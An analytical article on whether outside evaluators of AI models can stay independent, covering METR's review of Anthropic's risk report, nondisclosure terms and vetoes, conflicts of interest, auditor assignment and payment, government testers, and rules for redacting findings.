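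A short test makes a low label more likely, because the evaluator has less time to discover what the model can do. Suppose a team has a 10 per cent chance each day of finding the technique that brings out a dangerous ability. It would find it 34 per cent of the time in four days (1 − 0.9⁴) and 88 per cent of the time in 20 days (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the company then reports that outside experts found nothing alarming, readers may be reassured even though the test was rushed.

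METR's review of Anthropic's February Risk Report is an example of better access. Anthropic gave METR an unpublished supplement with an internal review of the report, some results of its monitoring for faster AI research, and details of the staff survey. METR also drew on an earlier review, in which it had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A small team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff. But METR began work on 6 March, about a month after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so its criticism could not affect the original label.

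METR and Anthropic had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, and METR could have indicated where it had done so, but Anthropic removed nothing. Because the two organisations were still trying out the process, Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future.

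A veto can distort the public record even if the company rarely uses it. If three of ten reviews are unfavourable and companies suppress two of those, readers see one unfavourable review in eight. Anthropic gave METR a valuable protection against this by allowing it to tell the public throughout that a review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why. A reviewer that must keep the whole engagement secret lacks that leverage.

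METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. It acknowledges that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies. METR also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Accenture has a more conventional conflict, because another part of the firm works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. Neither company's press release addressed this conflict. None of this shows that either evaluator has changed a finding, and METR's review was quite critical. But readers know about METR's ties because METR disclosed them, and evaluators have no common rules on what they must disclose.

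### Can the auditors be captured too?

Using outside auditors does not guarantee honesty, as was seen in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In the United States, SB 813 allows a developer to pay its assessor at market rates, provided that neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar condition. These new rules deal with only part of the problem, because the assessor may still want the developer to hire it again.

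Suppose a testing firm earns $2 million a year from one AI developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. If an unwelcome finding raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, reporting it honestly costs the firm an average of $3 million in revenue (0.3 × 5 × $2 million), even though none of its fees depend on the results.

The Gujarat trial removed this dependence by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund. None of the American state laws is known to require either measure. SB 813 does let the agency withdraw approval from an organisation if a conflict of interest impairs its independence, and it requires approved organisations to report annually any changes in their funding.

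Randomly assigning auditors would be harder in AI than in Gujarat. NPR reports that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, and far fewer can test a model's knowledge of virology. If three were qualified, each would expect to examine the same developer about every third year, so it would have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked in nuclear safety, thinks people with the right expertise will probably have encountered company staff during their careers. Excluding all of them would leave auditors who might miss the problems.

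A common fund also wouldn't remove METR's incentive, because METR depends on the companies for access, not fees. Only a right of access would do that. A law could require developers to give evaluators a version of the model without refusals, enough computing power and at least 20 working days, regardless of what the evaluator had written about the last model. Kokotajlo wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Evaluators would also need a right to publish, because a developer whose permission they needed could still stop them from reporting what they found.

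Government testers don't need a developer's business, but they face political pressure. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and the president has called those who want to slow AI down "negative forces". An agency that answers to him might be too lenient with the industry as a whole, or too harsh on a company he dislikes. Requiring a judge's approval, as Anthropic proposes, would help against excessive harshness but not leniency, because a judge can't act until the department asks. That is a reason to let independent evaluators publish their findings even if the government makes the final decision.

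### What the companies want to keep

AI companies have good reasons to keep some control over outside reviews. A full account of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon, and a description of how a model works could help a competitor. SB 53 accommodates this by letting a developer redact what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The developer has to describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the company had removed dangerous information or merely embarrassing information.

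Outsiders may also know less than the company. METR didn't look deeply into whether AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields, because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat behind the American AI Security Act, thinks private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. An independent evaluator could therefore still be wrong, though Gottheimer's argument supports his case for testing by the National Security Agency more than it supports letting developers classify their own models.

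Longer reviews would also slow the companies down. Twenty working days is four weeks, about the time between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the model's release. SecureBio could have worked alongside OpenAI's testers during that period, but a developer that fixed a flaw partway through might have to give the evaluators a new version and more time. If the model turned out to be harmless, customers as well as the developer would lose out from the delay.

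Companies also want to correct mistakes before a report appears, and METR's review suggests that they can do this without a veto. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then completed the review on 27 April. It learned about the miscounted survey answer from its correspondence with Anthropic. For this exchange, Anthropic needed a chance to comment and a way to protect secrets.
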